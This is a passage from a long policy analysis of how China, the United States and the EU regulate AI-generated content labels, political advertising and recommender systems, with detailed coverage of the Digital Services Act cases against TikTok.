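China regulated recommender systems before it required labels on all generated content. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022, and its labelling measures followed in September 2025. Under the 2022 provisions, companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise the public must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch.

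| | Recommendation provisions (2022) | Labelling measures (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | The algorithm's type and uses, with the company's assessment of its own system | Material on the company's labelling, when it makes other required filings |
| What users receive | A notice that an algorithm is choosing content, the basic principles behind it, and a way to switch off personalization | A visible label on the item |
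| What goes into the file | Nothing | A record that the content is generated, with the provider's name or code and a reference number |

China's labelling measures put duties on the platforms that distribute content as well as on the companies that generate it. A platform must check the metadata of uploaded files and label an item as generated if the metadata marks it that way. If the metadata has no such mark but the uploader declares that the item is generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the item as suspected. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes China as the only country at the time of the research with nationwide rules that strictly required labels on every kind of generated content and covered its distribution online.

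Article 50 of the EU AI Act places no duty like China's on a platform that merely carries someone else's video. If a private user in France posts a deepfake for fun, the article requires only the hidden mark from the AI system's provider. In China, the user must declare the video and the platform must look for signs of AI. China's approach should catch more deepfakes, but it makes platforms inspect everything and guess about some of it.

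The Chinese measures cover distribution, but the labels they require don't record an item's audience. A platform that finds generated content must add its own name or code to the file's metadata. An investigator could tell from this that a video had passed through Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but not whether Douyin had shown it to a hundred people or ten million.

The 2022 provisions come closer. A filing can show what a recommender system is for and roughly how it works, and the regulator publishes short descriptions of the filed algorithms. But a description of the apprenticeship auction would cover bids and predicted responses without showing that people like Ann had missed the advert. Users can also turn off personalization, although the experiment on X suggests that this may do little for people who already follow accounts the algorithm found for them.

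### Election deepfakes in the United States

US rules on AI in elections come mainly from the states. Texas was among the first to act, making it a crime in 2019 to create a deceptive deepfake video and distribute it within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. By 2025, more than 25 states had laws on political deepfakes. Some forbid certain deepfakes close to an election, and many allow them with a disclaimer.

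California went further in 2024 with two laws. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content and exempted parody only if it carried a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Both laws were challenged in court by Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advert imitating Kamala Harris's voice, and by X and others.

Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. One problem was the size of the label, which had to be as large as the largest text in the video and would have filled the screen in Kohls's case. In August 2025 Mendez struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment's free speech protections, and AB 2655 for conflicting with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

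The rulings left in place a separate California law, which Kohls didn't challenge, that requires political committees to disclose substantial use of AI in their own adverts. Requiring campaigns to describe their own adverts is easier to defend than requiring everyone to label jokes about politicians. But the law doesn't cover anonymous accounts, which have the most reason to deceive.

During the 2026 US midterm campaign, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October. More than 70% of them had no AI disclosure, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). Not all of these broke a law, since the rules differ by state and some uses of AI were as minor as replacing stock footage. The true rate of non-disclosure could be higher, because AI videos are harder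 to identify when they are unlabelled.

With disclosure this patchy, a missing label is only weak evidence that a video contains no AI-generated material. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 political videos contain such material and 30% of those 200 are labelled. Then 60 videos have a label and 940 don't, and 140 of the unlabelled videos contain AI-generated material. The chance that an unlabelled video contains it is therefore about 15%, compared with 20% if no videos were labelled.

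Political campaigns may have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) showed people political adverts with and without AI disclaimers, and found that the disclaimers made viewers think worse of the candidate who ran the advert. A candidate who discloses AI use could therefore lose support to one who uses AI without disclosing it.

### Does a label change anyone's mind?

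For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

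Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The wording might partly explain it, because "expert AI model" is a rather flattering description and a plain "AI-generated" could have put more people off. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

Labels seem to matter more for factual claims. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, though the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The AI label lowered trust in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether AI or people had written them, because readers assumed that AI had produced them without human help. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on social media posts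 with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that said only that AI had made the content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it.

These results are reasonably consistent. An argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it, but the force of a video of a politician taking a bribe depends on the bribe having happened. A label on the video gives viewers a reason to discount it, though some won't. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed several hundred people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing, and many still judged the person guilty despite having read a warning and believing the video was fake.

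A label is a weak safeguard against persuasion by chatbots. Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views.

### What platforms do with the labels

Many platforms have their own labelling policies. Gao and colleagues collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content. Most of these focused on removing generated content that broke existing rules and disclosing the rest. Some also let users control how much of it appeared in their feeds. Labels can support these controls, because a platform can filter out only the content it has recognised as AI-generated.

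Platforms often failed to apply their policies. Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms in 2025 and found that only about 30% received the correct label. Hidden marks don't help viewers if the platform ignores them or strips them out on upload. When the Washington Post uploaded a deepfake video with intact metadata to eight platforms the same year, only YouTube disclosed that it wasn't real, and viewers had to open the video's description to find out.

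YouTube has since begun to label AI videos automatically (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). This is better than relying on uploaders, who may forget or lie. Meta announced a labelling policy in February 2024, but Reinisch (2026) warns in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but the worry is fair, because people will probably stop looking at the icon if an advert with a retouched background carries the same one as a fake confession.

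### Where an item came from and who received it

Labels are most useful against fraud and impersonation. A criminal who clones a manager's voice won't disclose it, so visible labels that rely on disclosure don't help. But if the cloning system adds a hidden watermark, a bank or phone company could check a recording for it automatically. Criminals can switch to software that adds no watermark, but that takes extra effort, and many people who cause harm with AI use whatever is popular and easy.

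Signed metadata can also help prove that something is real. A news agency can sign a photograph when its camera takes it and record each later edit, so that an editor elsewhere can check that nobody has added anything to the scene. This may become the more valuable use as fakes improve, because it doesn't depend on detecting them.

A case from January 2024 shows the limits of this kind of evidence. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Pindrop, a company that analyses audio for signs of fraud, traced the voice to software from ElevenLabs, but this did not identify who had sent the calls. Investigators identified the sender, a political consultant named Steve Kramer, by tracing the calls back through the phone companies that had carried them. The Federal Communications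 Commission fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number that the calls came from. That offence concerns how the calls were distributed, and it would have applied even if a human impressionist had recorded the message.

Platforms keep records of which users they showed a video to, but neither Article 50 of the EU's AI Act nor China's labelling measures require them to release those records. The EU's separate law on political advertising does require some disclosure of an advert's audience.

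## The EU's political advertising law: disclosing who was targeted

The EU's rules on political adverts require more disclosure about distribution than any of the labelling laws. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It entitles people who see a political advert to find out which groups the advertiser wanted to reach and whether AI helped to choose them. It covers delivery as well as targeting. Its preamble acknowledges that delivery algorithms are opaque and can produce results the advertiser didn't intend. This may explain why populist parties' adverts reached more men than other parties' adverts did in 2024.

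Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU shortly before the law took full effect, so many of the adverts it would have covered no longer run, at least officially.

### What counts as political

An advert by or for a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a government minister, is political unless it is purely private or commercial. An advert by anyone else is political if it is both likely and designed to influence an election, how people vote, or the making of a law or regulation. Normally, somebody must have paid for the advert. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity don't count, and neither does journalism unless a third party paid for it.

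The law covers much more than election campaigns. For example, a Dublin housing charity's advert for its advice line probably isn't political, but one urging renters to support a bill to freeze rents is, even if the next election is years away.

### The charity's notice

Say the charity finds a platform that still accepts political adverts and asks it to show the rent-freeze advert to renters under 35. The label must identify the advert as political, name the charity and the bill, and state that the platform used targeting or delivery techniques. It must also lead to a fuller transparency notice, which covers the cost, the source of the money, the dates and, where feasible, the number of views. Because the platform used personal data, the notice must also include:

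- the groups the charity targeted, with the reasons for including or excluding people
- the categories of personal data involved
- the number of people who received the advert
- "meaningful information" about any AI system that helped with targeting or delivery.

The platform may use personal data for this only if it collected the data from the person concerned, so the charity couldn't, for example, upload a list of tenants bought from a letting agency. The person must also have explicitly agreed to the use of their data for political advertising. Agreeing to personalised adverts in general isn't enough. People who refuse must get an equivalent version of the service without political adverts. Platforms also can't use the data of anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age.

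Profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, ethnicity or health, is illegal for online political adverts even with consent. The ban also covers sensitive traits that a company infers from other data, whatever it calls the category.

This ban is easier to obey in targeting than in delivery. Age and renting aren't sensitive data, so the ban allows the charity's choice of audience. But a model that predicts who will respond to a rent-freeze advert could learn that followers of left-wing pages respond more. It would then be sorting people by political opinion even though nobody designed it to, and even its developers might find that hard to detect. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the EU's data protection authorities were still preparing guidance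 on the targeting rules this spring.

Suppose 50,000 renters under 35 on the platform have consented, and half of them are under 25. The platform shows the advert to 10,000 of these renters, 8,000 of whom are 25 or older.

- A voter who sees the advert could learn that the charity paid for it, what it cost, and that renters under 35 were the target group. The notice would also explain how to withdraw consent.
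- A journalist could read the same notice and then ask the companies involved for the records behind it. They must reply within a month, usually free of charge, though they may give sums of money as ranges.
- A regulator could demand the records within eight working days, or within 48 hours in the month before an election. A data protection authority could also check whether the 50,000 people had really consented.

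The information required in the notice would not reveal the tilt towards older renters. The notice would give the target group as renters under 35 and the audience as 10,000 people, and both entries would be the same if 8,000 of those people had been under 25. It also needn't include the number of eligible people, the model's predictions or rival advertisers' bids, so a reader couldn't work out why the platform chose these 10,000 people from the 50,000. A sentence explaining that software predicts who is likely to respond might count as "meaningful information" about AI.

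A regulator could probably find out more, because the company must keep records of the mechanisms and parameters it used for delivery. Journalists and approved researchers can also request information about targeting and delivery, but how much of those internal records they would get is unclear. Even if a regulator found the tilt, it might have no grounds to act under this law, which only encourages platforms to reduce discrimination in delivery.

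### One archive for all political adverts

The law requires a European repository that will hold all online political adverts and their notices. Adverts must stay available for seven years after they last run. Anyone, including people who never saw the charity's advert, could then look it up and compare it with one from a landlords' association, even if the two ran on different platforms.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/818*, adopted on 9 April 2026, sets out the technical arrangements. Each entry will identify the advert, link to it where possible and include the contents of its transparency notice. Publishers will be able to send entries automatically.

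Since the entries come from the notices, they will probably have the same gaps. Meta's own repository was more informative in one way, because it also gave the age and gender figures needed to compare the audiences of populist parties with those of other parties.

The Commission launched a pilot version of the EU's political ad repository on 12 October 2026, a year after the law took full effect. Use of the pilot is voluntary, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The duty to submit adverts will begin only with the official launch, and the Commission hadn't yet set a date for that.

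### Why Google and Meta left

Google announced its withdrawal almost a year in advance. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) said that the law's definition of political advertising could cover adverts on an extremely wide range of issues, that Google lacked reliable data on local elections across 27 countries, and that the company expected key technical guidance to arrive very late. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) objected to the law's complexity and to its restrictions on targeting and delivery, which Meta expected to make adverts less relevant. Neither company mentioned consent, but Meta's objection to the restrictions presumably includes it.

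Google was right to worry about the guidance. The Commission published its guidelines on identifying political adverts on 8 October 2025, two days before the law applied in full. Both companies had stopped taking such adverts by then.

The breadth of the definition is a less convincing reason to leave. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bans political advertising as the EU law defines it, so Google still has to recognise the adverts that it described as difficult to identify reliably.

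Sifaoui (2025), in *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, offers another explanation for platforms' withdrawal from political advertising. Engineers designed advertising systems to get results quickly, not to keep records an inspector could follow from a person's consent to an advert's delivery. Complying would mean rebuilding central parts of those systems, so it was rational to withdraw, at least for a while.

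This is plausible for delivery, but it doesn't explain why the companies couldn't have met the simpler requirements. Meta says it has verified political advertisers since 2018 and published information about their spending and targeting. Google has required political advertisers to verify their identity since 2019.

The German opinion piece *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (Dachwitz, 2026) argues that the two companies banned political adverts out of calculation. They had little money to lose. German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026), an article by Who Targets Me, which campaigns for transparent political advertising. The EU law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which for Meta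 would be more than $15 billion at its current rate of revenue. Even a company that could comply might decide that political adverts weren't worth the risk.

### Adverts that ran anyway

The bans didn't remove all political adverts. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the civil liberties group Liberties, describes three Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle or news outlets but promoted videos of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. The pages ran 1,257 paid adverts between October 2025 and January 2026, and Meta classified only 45 of them as political. If a platform doesn't classify an advert as political, the public doesn't get the extra information about spending and targeting.

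Meta also reviewed many adverts late. Pages affiliated with Fidesz, then the governing party, ran 456 adverts in six weeks. Meta had classified 31% of them as political by 13 February 2026 and 71% three days later. The opposition party Tisza ran none on the pages that researchers monitored. When a platform enforces a ban this loosely, the advertisers most willing to ignore it benefit.

Enforcement remained uneven as Hungary's April election approached. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found that Meta often removed individual adverts quickly, but one page kept its campaign going by republishing the same AI-generated videos. Google removed none of the adverts researchers reported. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that politicians' adverts were still appearing on Meta's platforms in Ireland in September,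 and that Meta rejected them when it became aware of them.

Public records also got worse. Google removed seven years of EU political adverts from its archive, and Meta merged its political archive into its general one, which made it harder to use. Bressanelli and Bernardi recommend that political adverts published despite a ban should still go into the European repository. That would help, but only if someone identified those adverts as political.

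It isn't always clear who should enforce the law. A freedom of information request in January 2026 indicated that Hungary had not designated an enforcement authority. Ireland divides the work among its electoral commission, media regulator and data protection authority. Companies generally answer to the country where they have their main EU base, and the law sets maximum fines but no minimum. Bressanelli and Bernardi warn that companies could base themselves in a lenient country. Ireland allows fines up to the EU maximum, but it caps the additional daily penalty for a continuing offence at €1,000, a very small amount for a company the size of Meta.

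### Who lost a way to reach voters

The bans may have hurt some parties more than others. Who Targets Me calculates that the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) accounted for about €385,000 of the €14 million spent on political adverts on the major platforms before the 2025 election, or 2.75%. The Greens spent around ten times as much as the AfD, and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent about five times as much. The group argues that removing the adverts shifted online campaigning in the AfD's favour and probably helped shape the September 2026 election in the state of Saxony-Anhalt.

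The spending figures show which parties used the tool most, but not how many votes it won them. When Meta removed political adverts from some Americans' feeds in 2020, researchers detected no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. German parties could also spend the money on other things. The AfD's result might have been much the same if the adverts had continued.

Charities face a different problem, because the law's definition of political advertising covers campaigns on issues as well as elections. The Dublin charity can still advertise its advice line on Google, but not its support for the rent-freeze bill. Bressanelli and Bernardi report concern that a broad reading of the law could hinder civil society groups, but they don't measure the harm. Google said affordable online adverts are particularly valuable to smaller campaigns. A large party can move its budget to television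 or posters more easily than a charity with a few hundred euros to spend.

### Paid adverts and unpaid posts

For years, Google and Meta disclosed who paid for political adverts without leaving the market, so disclosure alone may not drive platforms away. The EU law combined disclosure with separate consent, limits on data and heavy potential fines, and the companies' departure doesn't show which of these was decisive. Who Targets Me thinks a law limited to transparency and verifying advertisers would probably have kept them. Lawmakers should at least expect a company to consider leaving when it earns little from the activity they want to regulate.

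The European Commission may be willing to adjust the rules. Its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) describes a meeting planned for 4 November to review early experience and make compliance easier. But changing the rules wouldn't necessarily bring Google and Meta back.

They also wouldn't cover ordinary posts. The charity can still post its rent-freeze video on its Facebook page for free. If Facebook's software ranks the video highly, it could reach far more than the 10,000 people in the paid campaign, but nobody would have to publish a notice about who saw it. The same is true of a party leader's posts. The experiment on X suggests that this kind of distribution can affect political views too.

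The rules don't cover a post that nobody paid for, but an influencer whom a party pays to publish a political message has to follow them, even if the platform receives nothing. The law's article on the European repository contains no exemption for small publishers, though Liberties believes that influencers wouldn't have to submit such posts to it because they are small businesses. To enforce the rules, a regulator would first have to discover the payment, which may have been a free trip.

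## TikTok's For You feed under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applies to the software that decides who sees a party leader's unpaid video, even though the EU's political advertising law doesn't apply to the video itself. The DSA places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok and now ChatGPT. The European Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

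TikTok's main feed, For You, is an endless series of videos that software picks for each user. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) explains that Facebook and Twitter relied heavily on whom a person knew or followed, while TikTok relies more on the interests people reveal by watching. Users have less direct control as a result, because unfollowing an account does little to change a feed that wasn't built around accounts.

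### What the law requires and who learns what

| Article | What the company must do | What this produces | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain its main ranking criteria and why some matter more than others | A general description | Everyone |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | An alternative feed | Users who choose it |
| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its service poses to society, and reduce them | A yearly report on the risks and the measures taken | The Commission, then the public, minus confidential passages |
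| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | An opinion on whether it complies | The Commission, then the public, minus confidential passages |
| 39 | Keep an ad repository | Each advert's content, payer, dates, main targeting criteria and number of people reached | Everyone |
| 40 | Give access to data | Records from inside the company, and easier access to public posts | Regulators and qualifying researchers |

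Suppose Clara, a 17-year-old in Lyon, has been watching videos about losing weight, and TikTok keeps showing her more. Article 27 lets her find out that her viewing affects her recommendations, but probably not how much. Article 38 lets her switch to a feed that doesn't use profiling. In *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, Szymielewicz finds that such feeds are poor on the largest platforms. They usually show posts in chronological order or by popularity, no platform makes them the default, and many people who try one switch back. On X, people who turned the algorithm off still followed accounts it had recommended. That should matter less on TikTok, so switching might help Clara more than it helped X's users, if she could tolerate the other feed.

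The ad repository won't help her, because the videos aren't adverts. Even for adverts, it gives the advertiser's targeting criteria and the size of the audience, which aren't enough to show whether delivery was skewed. The DSA separately bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or religion.

Articles 34 and 35 go furthest because they can force a company to change its default feed, not just describe it or offer an alternative. The company must consider how the design of its recommender system contributes to risks including illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, damage to elections, and harm to children or mental health. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. These duties apply even if no individual video is illegal or breaks TikTok's own rules.

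Article 40 could supply the most direct evidence. A researcher with approved access might ask how many 17-year-olds who watch one weight-loss video see ten more the same day. But Szymielewicz describes both this data-access system and the audits as in their infancy. Euronews (2026) reported that in October 2025 the Commission also accused TikTok and Meta of making it hard for researchers to get even public data.

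### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 after a very popular TikTok campaign. On 6 December the constitutional court unanimously annulled the result. According to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), the court relied partly on reports from Romania's intelligence services about Russian influence operations. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December.

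The Commission is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election, not whether TikTok decided the result. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the investigation covers TikTok's policies on political adverts and paid political content, and the risk that people could manipulate its recommender system with coordinated or automated accounts.

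Such manipulation might exploit the way TikTok tests new videos. According to Meßmer and Degeling, TikTok first shows a new video to a small number of users, then uses their reactions to decide whether to show it more widely. Suppose 300 people see a candidate's video at this stage and 15 like it, a rate of 5%. If 60 fake accounts also watch and like it, the rate rises to 75 out of 360, or 21%. TikTok might then show the video to thousands of real people because its software counted the fake likes as real ones.

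Almost two years later, the case is still open, and the law sets no deadline for closing it. On 8 October 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence, and that other European elections could provide more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). In September, Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish its results, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

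TikTok says that in 2024 it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians. That figure doesn't measure how many people had already seen the networks' videos. Szymielewicz points out that nobody outside the company knows whether it has changed its recommender system since the election. Romanians have voted again, and other countries have held elections, without the public knowing whether the same tactics would still work.

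Even complete records of who saw Georgescu's videos wouldn't show whether TikTok changed the election result, because there was no comparison group like those in the feed experiments. The Commission doesn't need to prove that votes changed, because TikTok's duty is to manage a foreseeable risk. This makes the case easier to bring, but it may disappoint Romanians who want to know what happened.

### Endless scrolling and minors' videos

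The Commission opened a separate, broader investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. It has issued three sets of preliminary findings from that investigation this year. In each case, TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion, before the Commission decides whether TikTok broke the law.

The first set, published on 6 February, concerned addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission reasoned that a constant supply of new videos rewards people for continuing and puts them on "autopilot". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the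 app at night and how often people opened it.

TikTok already had tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission considered them too easy to dismiss. It also thought parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the changes sought include disabling features like infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them through every means available, The Journal reported.

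The findings of 24 July were about young people who make videos. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains that minors can make their accounts public. Anyone can then watch their videos, even without a TikTok account, and For You can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

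The European Commission wants minors' videos to be visible by default only to people the minors have accepted. Older minors could choose a wider audience within TikTok, but the Commission wants the company to stop recommending minors' videos through For You. These recommendations could harm the person in the video. A 16-year-old's dance video may be harmless to everyone who watches it but still put her at risk if the software recommends it to an audience of adult strangers, and that risk would not be apparent from the video or any one viewer's feed.

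### More of the same

The findings published on 6 November deal most directly with ranking. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a person interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

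Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as videos of people showing what they eat in a day. One such video is unlikely to hurt Clara, but hundreds in a row might. The Commission therefore isn't asking TikTok to remove anything.

TikTok has a "not interested" button and other ways to steer the feed, but the Commission says they are too weak. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission found that the software prioritizes viewing time over people's requests to see less of something. Martin adds that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the button stops working after a while.

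A simplified score, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Suppose a video gets 4 points for each minute the software predicts Clara will watch, and loses 1 point each time she presses "not interested" on a similar video. The software predicts she will watch a weight-loss video for 0.9 minutes and a cooking video for 0.4.

| | Weight-loss video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Before she presses the button | 3.6 | 1.6 |
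| After one press | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| After two presses | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After three presses | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Clara has to press the button three times before the cooking video ranks above the weight-loss videos. If the penalty wears off after a week, the weight-loss videos come back, and their expected viewing time rises again if she can't help watching them. TikTok could still truthfully tell her that the button affects her recommendations.

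The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Szymielewicz illustrates the sensible argument against using viewing time with an analogy from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre. A party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it, thinking the guest wants more, when the guest is trying to eat healthily.

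But removing viewing time altogether is a blunt remedy, because it applies to cooking videos as much as to weight-loss videos. Many people never tell an app what they want, so TikTok would have to rely on their likes, which can be just as impulsive, or on whatever is popular. Some people have good reasons for watching many videos on a painful subject, for instance while recovering from an eating disorder. Giving more weight to the "not interested" button, and making its effect last, would be a smaller change that addresses Clara's complaint directly.

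TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent how the platform works. It also says it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see.

Outsiders can't easily judge between the Commission and TikTok. According to Martin, officials studied some 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design, and obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. They didn't need the exact algorithm, which is encouraging for other regulators because they can test what a feed does without understanding every part of the model. But the officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can inspect the evidence in the file, but independent researchers can't yet check how much repetition the Commission found or how strongly it linked that repetition to harm.

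### TikTok's own assessment

Some of the best public evidence against TikTok comes from its own risk report. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 edition, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people's well-being even when each video is allowed. The dispute is therefore about how well TikTok measured the problem and what it did next.

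The report rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the category's risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means spacing out or avoiding similar videos on sensitive themes. Isola points out that TikTok doesn't say in the report how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. TikTok could have perfect removal figures and still show Clara 30 permitted weight-loss videos in a row.

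A useful test would compare people who have the safeguard with people who don't. If similar videos made up 40 of the next 100 for people without it and 35 for people with it, dispersion would have a small effect. TikTok seems to have been able to make this comparison. According to Martin, an internal review reported by Bloomberg showed that TikTok had withheld a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review suggests that TikTok could have told regulators how much difference its safeguard made, though it doesn't establish that the change would have saved Nasca.

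The Commission has already used the case to shape new legislation. The KIDS Act, which it proposed in September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by adding one survey question to an otherwise unchanged system.

### What the auditors checked

TikTok's yearly audit should have caught at least some of this. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first round of audits of recommender systems under Articles 27 and 38 and found that auditors had no common definitions or methods.

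The law leaves several terms undefined, so some companies supplied their own definitions. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems. TikTok defined these as "broad categories of signals", such as information about the user, the content and the user's interactions. A platform can describe such categories accurately without revealing that viewing time outweighs the "not interested" button. Pinterest stayed closer to the law's wording, and Google and X supplied no definition. The law also requires platforms to let people change their feed through a "directly and easily accessible" control. TikTok gave its auditor a definition of "easily accessible", but the published report blacks it out, so the public can't tell what standard TikTok met.

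The auditors' methods differed just as much. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, a fuller version of Chapman's article, sets out how they checked the controls that let users change their recommendations:

| Platform | How the auditor checked the controls |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Questioned managers and judged that the controls were easy to reach |
| X | Reviewed public information and internal documents |
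| Snap | Inspected code and documents |
| TikTok | Walked through the controls and examined their design and implementation |
| YouTube | Inspected code and documents, and compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |

Only YouTube's auditor clearly describes checking whether the recommendations themselves changed. X's auditor cut back its planned tests of other requirements because the experts it needed weren't available.

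TikTok's auditor concluded that the controls did "appropriately alter" how the recommender systems performed. The Commission now says the controls are too weak. The two conclusions may be compatible, because the auditor examined an earlier version of TikTok and a control can change a feed without changing it enough. An audit that tests only whether a control has any effect will pass controls that are too weak.

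The companies also choose and pay their auditors, much as Meta paid Guidehouse to check its housing adverts. Before the first audits, Meßmer and Degeling warned that platforms could use them to look responsible without changing much, which they called "audit-washing". Payment probably doesn't fully explain the weak methods, though. YouTube's auditor was paid in the same way and still tested results, and TikTok's auditor did report a failure to comply with part of Article 27. Oddly, it then asked TikTok to evaluate its own settings against internal benchmarks.

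Chapman recommends common definitions and minimum standards of evidence. The before-and-after test would be a good place to start, because it is cheap and doesn't require the auditor to understand the whole model. For TikTok, an auditor could run it as a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated accounts to see what a system shows to different kinds of user. The accounts would watch weight-loss videos and press "not interested" on half of them, and the auditor would count how many similar videos each account sees over the next week. Later audits may have improved, but the first round gave the public little reason to trust an audit that found no problems.

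### Why X has already paid

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. X's blue check mark once showed that the company had verified who was behind an account, but X later sold it to any subscriber. The Commission found this deceptive. It also found that X's ad repository left out essential information, such as who had paid for an ad, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted its public data.

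None of these findings concerned how X ranks posts, and a violation there would be much harder to prove. An official can open the repository and see that the payer's name is missing, but showing that a ranking system creates a risk to mental health takes thousands of videos and a team of psychologists. In the same month, TikTok avoided a fine over its own ad repository by making binding commitments to improve it. The Commission has resolved transparency disputes with both platforms, while its cases about ranking continue.

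The fine could still indirectly help researchers study ranking. Researchers who can collect public posts can see which ones become popular and look for signs of coordinated accounts. But they would need data from inside the company to find out which users saw those posts and why the software selected them.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

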